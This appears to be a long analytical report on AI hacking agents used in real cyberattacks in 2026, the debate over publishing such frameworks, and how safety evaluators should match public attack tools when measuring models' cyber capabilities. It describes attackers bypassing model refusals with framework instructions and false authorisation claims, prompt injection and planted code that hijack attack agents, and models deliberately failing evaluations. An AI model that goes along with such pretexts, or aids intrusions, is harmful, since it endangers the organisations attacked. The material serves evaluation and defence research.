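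CrowdStrike also found that the ARTEX agents sometimes entered more than 1,500 commands an hour, while a human attacker typically enters up to 40. The higher rate does not mean the attacks succeeded more often, since many of an agent's requests lead nowhere. Criminals were also using conventional programs to send thousands of requests an hour long before language models existed.

The planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in a single intrusion. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, reading them would cost $140, or 28 times the estimate for an average Cairn project. The cheap attacks on shops are therefore a poor guide to what a determined group will spend on a valuable target.

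### Warnings in October and November

In September, Google's threat researchers wrote that the most advanced attackers were only beginning to move from simple prompts to agents. By late October, so many cases had come to light that security companies and governments began to issue general warnings. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October, gave advice on recovering from highly automated intrusions. The group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) followed on 16 November and concluded that such activity had crossed "a significant threshold". According to Sabin, one of its cases was an intrusion into the American aerospace sector using Cairn.

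Besides ARTEX, attackers have used CyberStrikeAI, according to research by the security company Kaspersky that Zeljka Zorz (2026) covers in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*. TechRadar describes attacks in which criminals used AntiFox, a modified version of ARTEX, to search for passwords and access to Amazon's cloud services. In some of these cases, the criminals had already broken into a web server, and the security company Arctic Wolf couldn't determine how, so AntiFox may have helped only with the later stages.

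In its 13 November notice on ARTEX, the FBI warned that attackers of various kinds had used the framework since at least August, in industries ranging from finance to healthcare. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI also said that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks against many targets at once.

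This last claim matters most for judging the danger of public tools, but the public cases only partly support it. Vapor Panda and Storm-0940 are experienced groups, and the operator of the shop campaign had automated the supply of targets, which also takes some skill. None of these cases involves a person who clearly couldn't have attacked anyone without the framework.

The notice isn't fully independent confirmation of the companies' findings, either. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) notes that the notice refers to outside research, including a count of exposed ARTEX consoles. The notice also includes details that match CrowdStrike's account, such as agents searching for computers that lack CrowdStrike's software.

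A second warning, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), followed on 5 December. "Super intelligence" is the bureau's term for AI systems such as these. The warning adds law enforcement to the list of targets and draws partly on reports made directly to the FBI. By 26 November, Italy and Switzerland had also warned about attacks by autonomous agents, according to *FBI details ARTEX indicators and AI defense advice* (Ferris, 2026).

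Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence connecting ARTEX to the failures at Microsoft, several American banks and the US aviation authority that coincided with the warnings. Officials hadn't linked any of the failures to AI or to a cyberattack.

### Which models did attackers use?

Most of the known campaigns used cheap Chinese models, although some attackers also used Claude.

| Campaign | Models or agents |
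|---|---|
| Cairn, espionage | GLM 5.2 (13 operations), DeepSeek V4 Flash (8), DeepSeek V4 Pro (4) |
| Cairn, online shops | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Code |
| ARTEX, South Korean finance | Claude agents |
| ARTEX, Vapor Panda | DeepSeek and an unidentified commercial model |

The details of the shop campaign come from *ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний* (Antipov, 2026), and those of the South Korean case come from Bot Mutiny.

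According to the FBI, DeepSeek's Flash models dominate on the ARTEX systems that investigators have examined. The bureau says this is because the models are capable enough, inexpensive and willing to help when the user describes the work as penetration testing. In the Cairn espionage campaign, neither GLM nor DeepSeek refused. The framework's standard instructions already forbade refusals, and the attackers added a claim that a client had authorised the work.

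Safeguards on commercial models don't seem to have stopped all attackers from using them. In the South Korean case, investigators found histories of the attacker's Claude Code sessions. These cases don't show how often Claude refused, because an attack that a model refuses to start leaves little evidence on a victim's network.

Sam Rubin, who leads Unit 42, told Sabin that open-weight models were "getting close to frontier-level capabilities". The campaigns show only that models well below the most capable ones were good enough to exploit common weaknesses. Peng and colleagues' comparison of thirteen frameworks used an older DeepSeek model, so it resembles these attackers' set-ups more closely than a test of a leading commercial model would.

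Attackers also don't seem to choose the frameworks with the best scores. Criminals have used CyberStrikeAI, although it did worse than two general coding agents in that comparison. They may value convenience, familiarity or instructions in their own language more than a higher benchmark score.

### What people still did

People chose the targets in all the campaigns described here, and in several they did much more. In the shop campaign, before the agents started, someone had prepared a list of sites with between 200,000 and 1.5 million visits, and a conventional program had checked that each site accepted orders.

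The Cairn spies also prepared some of their attacks. One task against a semiconductor equipment supplier included network addresses and shared passwords that somebody had gathered beforehand. The spies apparently compared models too, switching from DeepSeek's Flash model to the stronger Pro model when they couldn't break into a target.

Vapor Panda's operators intervened during the attacks. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts with messages in Chinese, labelled "human instruction", in which operators told the agents what to do at important points. At one European government body, an operator supplied authentication keys from 2022, and the agent used them to read people's email. That success should not be credited to the agent alone, because it depended on keys that someone had stolen years earlier.

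Between these interventions, the agents worked on their own. They pursued several routes at once and changed their approach when one failed. The human role was like that of a manager who assigns tasks to a large team and occasionally helps with a difficult one.

The same software may achieve more in a real attack than in a benchmark, at least when a skilled person is supervising it. Most tests in the previous section gave the agent a target and no further help, whereas an attacker can supply a stolen password, suggest a new direction or stop a hopeless attempt.

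### How noisy were the agents?

The agents made little effort to hide. McCarthy and Ramati describe agents that tried large numbers of passwords, created test accounts and checked every reachable part of a site. Many also labelled their work with words such as "pentest" or with consecutive task numbers. The FBI found account names created within seconds of one another and traffic containing the name ARTEX.

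These habits make an attack easier to notice, but not necessarily easier to stop. Wiz tracked one campaign against more than a dozen organisations in which the attackers sent almost every request through a different home or office internet connection. They used more than 220 addresses against a single target, so blocking them one by one would have achieved very little.

Faster attacks also make alarms less useful. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin that criminals who want money may only need to take something valuable before anyone responds. If an agent gains full control in 12 minutes, as happened at DIVD, a security team that reads its alerts an hour later is too late to prevent it. The FBI therefore advises organisations to cancel stolen passwords and isolate affected computers automatically.

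Noise is a bigger problem for spies, who usually want to stay in a network for months. In some of the ARTEX attacks listed by the FBI, security software blocked the agents when they tried to move to the most important computers.

### How far can we trust the evidence?

Much of what we know comes from attackers who failed to protect their own systems. ARTEX originally left its control panel open to the internet, often with a standard password, and many operators never changed these settings. In early November, the internet-scanning company Censys found 1,465 computers with exposed ARTEX control panels. The FBI notice puts the number at more than 1,600.

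We can't assume that every one of these consoles belongs to an attacker. Only about 10% of the computers in the Censys study also ran another tool common in attacks, and NorForge found that some open Cairn panels belonged to legitimate penetration testers. Such counts also miss people who protect their panels. They may be more skilled and successful than the attackers we know about, but we can't tell from these records.

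Carelessness isn't a reliable sign of an amateur. Snorre saw no obvious state activity on the open Cairn panels and suggested that state hackers would know how to secure them. But ten days later, CrowdStrike published findings on Vapor Panda, whose ARTEX server had at times exposed its tools, target files and transcripts.

Known cases are also biased towards agents that label their own traffic, because investigators may mistake an unlabelled agent for a human. The FBI has warned that attackers can change the labels after their first checks. If more of them do so, the number of known ARTEX attacks could fall while the real number rises.

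CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October. Some of the increase is probably real, since incident response firms also reported a surge in requests for help. But some may reflect better detection, because October was also when investigators learned from reports on ARTEX what to look for.

Nearly all the detailed reports come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Wiz sell products that detect such attacks, so alarming results help their sales. The reports also overlap, because Wiz works with Google's threat researchers as internal partners and the FBI notice repeats findings from several companies. Five warnings may therefore be based on the same few investigations.

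However, these companies have access to victims' networks and attackers' servers that academic researchers rarely get. Some of their conclusions are also more modest than a company would probably draw if it only wanted to frighten its customers. Unit 42 found that ordinary precautions still work, and Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko that the attacks weren't "showcasing anything new" apart from their speed and scale.

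The hardest problem is that nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without the tools. Vapor Panda had been breaking into governments for years before it used ARTEX. CrowdStrike believes the framework let a small team pursue more targets than it could have by hand. That is plausible, but CrowdStrike gives no figure for how many organisations the group attacked or broke into in a typical 11 days before ARTEX.

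Even a clear increase after an attacker adopted ARTEX wouldn't show how much the framework itself contributed, because the attacker might have switched to a better model or obtained more stolen passwords at the same time. In the South Korean and shop campaigns, the attackers had both Claude Code and a hacking framework, and investigators can't repeat the attacks with only one of them.

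## Can a published hacking tool be withdrawn?

In autumn 2026, after attackers had used ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI against real organisations, the owners of both frameworks removed the code from GitHub. Both tools remained available because other people had copied the code and kept distributing it.

### ARTEX after 8 October

ARTEX was on GitHub for less than 11 weeks. Its author, who publishes as Autumn-27, released it on 26 July and withdrew it around 8 October, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). The author denied any connection with the attacks and announced that ARTEX would become closed source and receive no more updates. GitHub shows the same error page for deleted and private projects, so outsiders can't tell whether the author erased the code or only hid it.

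An English translation appeared on GitHub on the day of the withdrawal. By 24 November, it had more than 6,900 forks, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). A fork is an independent copy of a project's code that any GitHub user can make with one click. Some people fork a project only to bookmark it, so the count probably overstates the number of users.

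The number of ARTEX control panels open to the internet is a better measure of use. The security company Intezer found 8,427 between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the withdrawal. About 4,200 were online in the final week. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026), published on 5 November, counted only 1,608 live panels, though the two companies may have searched differently.

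The growth in new panels started before the withdrawal. Fewer than ten appeared each week in August, which leaves roughly 800 for the five and a half weeks before the withdrawal, or about 150 a week. The rate then rose to between 900 and 1,300 a week. The Hacker News concludes that the withdrawal had the opposite of its intended effect, but several ARTEX attacks also became public in October, and many more people learned that the tool existed. Nobody knows how fast it would have spread if the author had left the code online.

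The count also includes researchers and legitimate testers, and it counts a user twice if they move to a new server. Half of the panels were reachable for eight days or less, so many people may have tried ARTEX only briefly.

The FBI and Google both mention a paid edition, ARTEX PRO, but neither names the seller. The Hacker News lists ARTEX-Pro among the renamed forks, so the seller may be someone other than the original author.

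### ThreatBook's eight weeks with CyberStrikeAI

The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026. Researchers had already publicly linked the tool to an attacker who broke into hundreds of firewalls, as Beauceron Security's *AI-powered attack kits go open source* describes.

ThreatBook promised to keep the open-source version of CyberStrikeAI available, according to *ThreatBook acquires CyberStrikeAI in red team push* (Veloso, 2026). ThreatBook also planned to add controls against misuse and sell a separate edition to companies.

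On 26 November, ThreatBook ended the open-source version of CyberStrikeAI with immediate effect because attackers were increasingly using it and similar tools. The project had more than 1,300 forks before its removal. Some independent forks were still available four days after the announcement, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

ThreatBook now offers only a closed edition, and only to "verified enterprises". The company had a commercial reason for the change, since a free version competes with a paid one. There is also a technical reason, because anyone who has the source code can delete the controls that ThreatBook had promised to add. A company can enforce such controls much better if it keeps the code private.

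### Why copies last, and what wears out

When an owner deletes a public project from GitHub, its forks remain, and each one contains all the code. GitHub can remove the forks, but not copies on other websites or on people's own computers.

ARTEX's AGPL-3.0 licence gives everyone lasting permission to copy, change and redistribute the code, provided they follow its conditions. The author can release future versions on stricter terms but can't cancel the permission for versions already published. For *I'm not going to remove the repository*, Cox (2026) asked several people who were still distributing ARTEX on GitHub in late November about requests to take it down.

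A search for "ARTEX" would also miss many copies of the tool. ReversingLabs, a company that checks software for hidden threats, examined 184 ARTEX builds and sorted them into 11 families of forks. Some had new names, such as AntiFox, and others were disguised with harmless-looking page titles.

A copy gradually becomes less useful without upkeep. A hacking framework relies on many other programs, and parts of it fail when one of those programs changes or disappears, as happened with many of the XBOW tasks. AI companies retire old models and change how software connects to new ones. Defenders learn to recognise the tool's patterns of activity and fix the weaknesses it looks for.

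A better model can more than make up for this decay if the framework can still connect to it. Repairing that connection is routine programming that a coding agent can often do.

At least some ARTEX forks seem to be maintained. One is a self-described "continuously maintained" version of the original. Another had reached version 0.7.0 by early December, according to Ransomfeed's *ARTEX Prompt Injection consente il dirottamento del worker di penetration testing*, although a version number alone doesn't show how much work has been done.

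### The developers' case for publication

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published CAI partly to make advanced security tools available to more than "well-funded private companies or state actors". This argument is weaker for small businesses than for researchers, because commercial users need a paid licence.

CAI's developers also accuse AI companies of giving a misleading picture of what their models can do in cybersecurity, and present CAI as an open way to check. Public tools do make such checks possible. Peng and colleagues, for example, could compare 13 frameworks on the same model only because the frameworks were public.

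Mohammad Osama, who developed HexStrike AI, defended its release in iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks*, arguing that attackers were already beginning to automate their work and that defenders could use the same technology to detect attacks and repair weaknesses faster. ThreatBook's chief executive, Xue Feng, made a similar argument when the company bought CyberStrikeAI. Feng wanted defenders to have the abilities that criminals and spies already had.

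The recorded attacks give this argument some support. The spies who used Cairn relied on common weaknesses, and a defender with the same tool could have found many of these first. It's unclear how often defenders do this, partly because quiet repairs, unlike successful attacks, don't make the news. ThreatBook put the number of networks with CyberStrikeAI at more than 2,300, but didn't report who had installed it or what they had fixed.

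### The case against

Critics think attackers gain more from these releases. Amit Weigman of Check Point told iTnews that the release of HexStrike AI would be concerning in any context because the tool would be so attractive to attackers. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) warns that such frameworks reduce the skill an attacker needs. Italy's national cyber response team says that the quality of an attack used to depend on the attackers' skill and resources, but agents now let even loosely organised attackers work effectively on a large scale.

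Governments have so far concentrated on defence. On 1 December, the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued guidance on protecting networks from these frameworks. Switzerland, Italy and Germany have issued similar alerts (Otto, 2026, *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*).

Defenders also have more work to do than attackers with the same information, because they have to repair every serious weakness, while an attacker can use a single one immediately. A repair may mean testing an update or interrupting a service that customers use.

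Vapor Panda, a group with years of experience, chose a free framework that was less than three months old, which presumably saved it some work. This weakens the common argument that attackers would build their own tools anyway, though some certainly could. Publication also helps the developers of later tools. For example, ARTEX's documentation cited Cairn as a design reference.

An attacker without access to a hacking framework can still use a general coding agent, and on short web-hacking tasks these do better than many specialised frameworks. The attacker would mainly lose conveniences, such as a control panel, a ready-made way to run many agents at once, and standard instructions that discourage the model from refusing. Losing these would hinder an attack on 1,000 websites much more than an attack on one.

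This dispute is older than language models. Metasploit, a security testing program, has been public since 2003. Osama accepted a comparison between the two tools, but said that Metasploit is a static collection, while HexStrike AI is "giving life to hacking tools". Critics worry about exactly this difference, because a Metasploit user has to know which attack suits a target, whereas an agent can choose for the user. Two decades of experience with Metasploit suggest that defenders can cope with public attack tools that require skill, but this is weaker evidence that they can cope with tools that require little.

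There is good evidence that ARTEX caused harm and very little that it helped defenders. This favours the critics, although the benefits would be much harder to see. An earlier ban on publication would not necessarily have prevented the attacks, because the attackers might have used Cairn or a coding agent instead.

### Risks to the people who run them

ThreatBook told users to question the safety of CyberStrikeAI forks. The company sells the official edition, so it benefits from this warning, but the case of ARTEX shows that the danger is real. YAC News describes a prebuilt copy of ARTEX on Docker Hub, a public software library, with a hidden backdoor that let outsiders take control of the computer running it. The copy had about 9,000 downloads, and in early November 62 internet-facing ARTEX installations were running it. Nobody had publicly reported any use of the backdoor.

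Official versions can be unsafe too. A public vulnerability record, GCVE's *Cybersecurity Ai*, lists a critical flaw in CAI from December 2025, rated 9.7 out of 10 for severity. The flaw could let an attacker insert commands through a tool that CAI's agents use. No fix was available when the record first appeared.

A target can also attack the agent. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) describes laboratory tests by two security companies. NebuSec directed ARTEX at six decoy services, and in 33 of 36 runs the agent ran code that NebuSec had planted there. Baldur Security also succeeded in a single run with a different model.

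NebuSec's decoys also contained eight direct instructions, and ARTEX followed none of them. It ran the planted code only when doing so looked like a normal part of its task. NebuSec designed the scenarios itself, so its success rate doesn't show how often a trap would work against real attackers.

The planted code ran in the same environment that held the operator's passwords and keys, although neither company showed that it could reach the rest of the computer. A criminal might lose access to a paid AI account this way, but a professional tester risks more because the tool may also hold clients' data. The flaw that Ransomfeed reports in an ARTEX fork could let a malicious website hijack an agent and reach other clients' data.

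### What testers should assume

Most of these faults endanger the operator but do not make the agent worse at breaking into other systems, so an unsafe tool still counts towards the public baseline. Removing a tool lowers that baseline only if it had the highest score, no other tool matches it, and every copy disappears or stops working. CyberStrikeAI scored well below the best framework in the comparison by Peng and colleagues, so the baseline on those tasks would stay the same even if all its forks vanished.

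New tools also keep appearing. In July 2026, the month ARTEX was released, the OECD's incident monitor listed another open-source hacking tool, T3MP3ST, as a hazard. The AI-generated entry, *AI Tool T3MP3ST Automates Hacking with Claude Code* (2026), reported no harm at that point.

The set of tools available to attackers therefore rarely shrinks, and an evaluator shouldn't remove one from a test plan just because its official page is gone. A withdrawal may cause more trouble for evaluators than for attackers, since a careful organisation can't run a stranger's fork without first checking that it's safe. Evaluators can avoid some of this by saving a copy of every version they test, which also lets them repeat the test later with a newer model.

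## Must evaluators at least match what attackers can download?

Evaluators who want to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous need tools at least as good as the public ones. Otherwise, an attacker could download something better and get more out of the model than the evaluators did. A general coding agent is often enough to meet this requirement, because it already beats most public hacking frameworks on short tasks. The requirement stops mattering once a test has found a dangerous ability, since better tools could only confirm it.

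### The argument

The case for matching public tools has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A safety test should put an upper bound on what a realistic attacker can do with the model.
2. A realistic attacker can have any public tool almost for free.
3. Some public tools improve a model's performance.
4. Therefore, a score that evaluators got with weaker tools is not an upper bound.

The idea that a test should start from the attacker is common in the evaluation literature. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends describing who might cause harm and how, then testing the abilities that would make a critical difference to those people. Its running example is software developers who use a model to carry out cyberattacks. A software developer can easily install a hacking framework, so a test without one would underestimate what such an attacker could do with the model.

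Some tests don't need to match what attackers can download. A company that only wants to know whether its new model is better than its last one can run both with the same modest scaffold, even though an attacker could do better with either.

Public tools are free to download, so an attacker pays only for the model and spends some time on installation. Withdrawing a tool rarely stops attackers from getting it, as the surviving copies of ARTEX show.

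The least certain premise is that public tools improve performance. Whether they do depends on the model and the task, and only a few specialised frameworks have beaten general coding agents on short tasks. If no public tool did better than the evaluator's own, the argument would make no practical difference, but with a new model, evaluators can't know whether one does until they test the public tools.

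Evaluators don't always need to match what attackers can download, because a score from a weak tool is still a lower bound, which can be enough for a decision. Suppose a company has decided to restrict any model that solves at least half of a set of tasks. If a plain agent solves 55%, the company can restrict the model without further testing. If a good coding agent solves only 10%, a public framework is unlikely to add the other 40 points on tasks of that kind. If the score is 42%, a better tool could change the decision, so the company has the most reason to test several.

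### From METR's guidelines to the EU's code

In its 2024 guidelines, METR asks for the best available scaffolding and tools. The guidelines cover autonomous abilities in general, but the reasoning applies to hacking. METR argues that even if nobody can steal or retrain a model, it is hard to set an upper limit on what users might achieve with clever prompts and tools, especially when many of them try different approaches.

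METR's standard was higher than the public baseline. At a minimum, the model should be able to reason in writing, use a command line and manage tasks too long for its memory. METR published some simple agents that could do this, but it expected AI companies to have significantly better ones.

The guidelines also describe how to tell whether a scaffold is good enough. Evaluators divide their tasks into a development set for improving the scaffold and a test set for the final score. They look at why the agent fails on the development set and try to fix the causes. They can stop when they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important types if new ones keep appearing.

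After the final test, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically and don't expect another team to do much better. Ideally, another team then tries. The statement makes "best available" a testable prediction, which would be wrong if an outsider with a downloaded framework scored 15 points higher a week later.

Later documents compared evaluators with attackers more explicitly. In March 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind listed PentestGPT among the systems relevant to measuring the upper bound of a model's cyber capabilities. A month later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, said that elicitation should be comparable to what "a motivated bad actor would carry out". It warned that if developers release a model widely without much elicitation, someone may later discover a technique that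 shows its safeguards were insufficient.

The European Union included a similar rule in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods". These methods must match both the capabilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects customers to use it. The examples include scaffolding and tools. An example safety framework from METR (2025), which draws on the code, also requires state-of-the-art elicitation and safety margins.

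By December 2025, outsiders were grading companies on this point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on whether they have justified that their elicitation matches the efforts of potential attackers. One company scored 75%. Its framework ties the effort spent on elicitation to the resources of the expected attackers, and mentions groups of agents and any tools that maximise performance. The company lost marks because the framework doesn't specify what resources it assumes those attackers have.

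None of these documents sets a downloadable hacking framework as the minimum. But a company can hardly claim to match potential attackers' capabilities if it ignores software that attackers are known to use.

### Defining the baseline

The public baseline for a model m is its highest score with any public scaffold:

B(m) = max score(m, s), for all s in S

Here S is the set of public scaffolds, and score(m, s) is the share of tasks model m solves with scaffold s. Every scaffold must have the same tasks, token budget and number of attempts. S should include general coding agents and simple loops as well as specialised hacking software, because an attacker will use whatever works.

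In the comparison by Peng and colleagues, the baseline for DeepSeek v3.2 was 88 out of 130, its score with CTFSOLVER. An evaluator who used only VulnBot would have reported 27.

An evaluator's score can be an upper bound on what attackers can achieve only if it at least matches the baseline. If it is lower, at least one downloadable tool does better with the same model, and attackers can use that tool.

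Matching what attackers can download may not be sufficient, because the formula covers only unmodified public tools. When Peng and colleagues removed the reference library from LuaN1aoAgent, the agent scored two points more than the best unmodified framework. That difference could be due to chance, but the change required no new code. Attackers can also spend more, combine tools or help the agent when it gets stuck.

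There is no obvious point at which elicitation is complete. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, and leaves open how much effort is appropriate. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful capability. The public baseline gives a minimum that outsiders can check, though it doesn't settle how much elicitation is enough.

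A result can also go out of date as new tools raise the baseline. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) states in a recital that developers should keep assessing serious risks after a model is on the market.

### Two tools can beat the better one

An attacker doesn't have to choose a single tool. Suppose that with the same model, tool A solves 12 of 40 tasks and tool B solves 14. Eight of the tasks are the same, so the number that at least one tool solves is

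12 + 14 − 8 = 18

An attacker with both tools therefore solves 18 of 40 tasks (45%). If S contains only A and B, the baseline formula gives 35%, the score of the better tool alone. To cover this attacker, evaluators have to count "B first, then A" as another scaffold.

The gain depends on how many tasks both tools solved. If B solved everything that A solved, adding A would solve no more tasks. If they solved no tasks in common, together they would solve 26 tasks (65%). Evaluators therefore need to publish which tasks each tool solved, because readers can't work out the combined result from the totals alone.

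The second tool also costs money. The attacker can usually tell whether an attack worked, so A only has to try the 26 tasks that B failed. That makes 66 attempts instead of 40, or 65% more.

Some of the gain may come from these extra attempts rather than from differences between the tools. In the tests by Dhakal and colleagues, running Codex with GPT-5 a second time added 11 tasks to the 70 it had already solved. A fair test would compare running B and then A with running B twice. If two attempts with B solve 16 tasks, the second tool accounts for only two of the four extra tasks.

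### The best of several scores is too high

Trying many tools creates a different problem, because the tool with the highest score was probably lucky as well as good. Suppose five tools are equally good, and each would solve 40% of tasks in the long run. On 40 randomly chosen tasks, the standard error of each score is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 40) ≈ 7.7 percentage points

If the errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the highest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard errors above the true value:

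1.16 × 7.7 ≈ 9 percentage points

The evaluator would typically report about 49% for a tool whose true solve rate is 40%. The overstatement grows with the number of tools and shrinks with the number of tasks:

| Equally good tools tried | 40 tasks | 100 tasks | 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 11.9 | 7.5 | 3.8 |

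Nine points is about the advantage that the best frameworks have shown over general coding agents. An evaluator could therefore run five equally good tools on 40 tasks and wrongly conclude that one of them is clearly better.

Evaluators can fix this by choosing the tool on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another. The winner's luck on the first set doesn't carry over, so its average score on the second is 40%. METR uses separate development and test sets for the same purpose, and treats a much higher score on the development set than on the test set as a sign that evaluators have fitted the scaffold too closely to the development tasks.

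Splitting the tasks makes the final score less precise: if an evaluator has only 40 tasks and uses 20 to choose a tool and 20 to score it, the standard error rises from 7.7 to 11 points. The evaluator can reduce this error by swapping the two halves, repeating the procedure and averaging the results. If one tool is better than the others, the evaluator may also fail to identify it from a small first set, and the reported score will then be below the true baseline.

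The overstatement is usually smaller than nine points, because tools that attempt the same tasks tend to do well or badly together. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement is about 6.4 points.

In a safety test, a score that is too high is usually less dangerous than one that is too low, but it can still distort comparisons between models. If evaluators try five tools with a new model but tried only one with the old model, they may report nine points of progress when there was none.

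This correction doesn't apply to the 45% in the two-tool example. That figure counts every task an attacker would solve by running both tools, so it doesn't depend on choosing the top scorer, whose score may be partly luck.

### When the evaluator's own scaffold is better

AI companies may object that their own scaffolds already outperform any public tool. Some probably do, because the companies know their models well and most public frameworks are not hard to beat. A company whose scaffold does so has already met the requirement.

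A company that claims its own scaffold outperforms public tools needs evidence from the model it is testing, since a comparison made using last year's model may no longer hold. The scaffold has to beat the best public tool rather than the average one, on tasks that the company didn't use to improve it. Running two or three leading public tools on a sample of tasks would test the claim with fairly little effort.

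An evaluator can solve more tasks than an attacker and still miss some of the model's abilities. If tool B from the earlier example is the company's own scaffold and tool A is public, the company solves 14 tasks and the attacker solves 12, so the company's total is a valid upper bound for an attacker who has only A. But the attacker can solve four tasks that the company recorded as failures. If one of those is the only task that involves industrial control systems, the company may wrongly conclude that the model can't attack them.

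Outsiders also have reason to want a company's results checked, because a low score may let it release its model sooner. METR raises the concern that a developer could adjust a model to fail the test tasks but keep most of its ability. Active elicitation by someone other than the developer makes this harder to hide. METR also considers it evidence of gaming if the score drops significantly after evaluators exclude or repeat runs.

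Companies can't always prove their tests were thorough by publishing their scaffolds. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities may be sensitive to share. A company that released an excellent hacking scaffold would raise the public baseline for everyone, including attackers. Companies can avoid this by publishing their scores, but not their scaffolds, next to the scores of named public tools.

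### When there are too many combinations

A complete test quickly becomes very large. Eight frameworks with three settings each, five attempts per task and 100 tasks require

8 × 3 × 5 × 100 = 12,000 runs

The model fees for 12,000 runs may be lower than expected. Codex with GPT-5 cost about 27 cents per XBOW task, and at that price the runs would cost about $3,200. Long tasks are more expensive. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long run on a simulated company network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so ten runs with each of the 24 combinations would cost about $20,000 per network.

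Staff time is probably the bigger obstacle. Someone has to install each framework safely, connect it to an unreleased model and find out whether a low score is due to the model's limits or a broken component.

METR allows evaluators to test only a subset of the combinations if they explain why they expect it to include the best performer. They could run all 24 combinations once on 20 tasks (480 runs), then run the best three five times on the other 80 tasks (1,200 runs). That is 1,680 runs, or 14% of the full test. Using different tasks for the choice and the final score also avoids inflating the score by picking the best performers.

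Such a quick selection can still discard the best tool by chance, since a score on 20 tasks is very imprecise. It can also favour the wrong kind of tool, because short exercises can fail to show the strengths of a scaffold like ARTEMIS. Evaluators who worry about long attacks should therefore include some long tasks.

### When real targets have defenders

Most tests take place on systems that nobody is defending. AISI acknowledged in July 2026 that its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that gains control of such a network might fail against a company with a good security team, so the scores could exaggerate the danger even if the model was tested without the best tools.

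*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) measures how often hacking agents reveal themselves while they work. Its 14 practice tasks are based on mistakes that such agents made in real, authorised security tests. Each task can be solved discreetly or carelessly, and the instructions don't favour either. Three language models then read the record of each run and decide by majority vote whether the agent exposed itself or broke other rules of careful work.

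| Model | Solved | Solved without exposure | Solved but exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% | 53.8% | 27.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.9% | 52.5% | 39.4% |
| GLM 5.2 | 86.6% | 50.4% | 36.1% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65.2% | 41.1% | 24.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47.1% | 40.0% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.6% | 35.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.8% | 34.8% | 29.0% |
| Trinity Large | 40.9% | 34.8% | 6.1% |
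| All 771 runs | 68.4% | 43.8% | 24.5% |

The agents exposed themselves in 36% of their successful runs. If a defender had stopped all of those attacks, the overall success rate would have fallen from 68% to 44%, and Kimi K3, which solved more than Claude Opus 4.8, would have fallen slightly behind it. A success rate therefore doesn't show how well a model would do against an alert defender.

These figures are rough. No human experts checked the panel's decisions, and the three judges were among the eight models tested. The result also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Every model solved one task without exposure in every run, while no model ever solved any of four others without exposure. Some of the mistakes, such as damaging data or drawing in uninvolved users, would be unacceptable for a professional tester but might not matter to a criminal.

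More importantly, the objection doesn't justify weaker tools. Defenders lower the success rate whichever scaffold the attacker uses, so evaluators should first measure the model's success rate with the best tools and then estimate how much defenders would reduce it. Suppose an evaluator uses a poor scaffold and gets 44% for a model that could reach 68%. The lower figure might be right for a well-defended bank, but it would be much too low for an online shop where nobody monitors alerts.

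An agent that reveals itself may also still succeed if it finishes the attack before anyone reacts. The StealthBench agents had no instructions to hide, so the test did little to elicit stealth. An agent with a scaffold designed for caution might reveal itself less often.

The type of access to the model also affected the results. When Dawson and Wood first ran GPT-5.6 Sol through an intermediary, a content filter interfered, and 50 of 70 runs contained no actions. With special access for security work directly from OpenAI, the same model succeeded in 64% of its runs. Dawson and Wood excluded Claude Opus 5 because it refused every time. An attacker with only ordinary access would face these obstacles too, but they reflect the safeguards rather than the models' ability.

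### When attackers already have open-weight models

An attacker who can't access a company's newest model can download an open-weight one. The company might argue that its model is dangerous only to the extent that it adds to what is already available.

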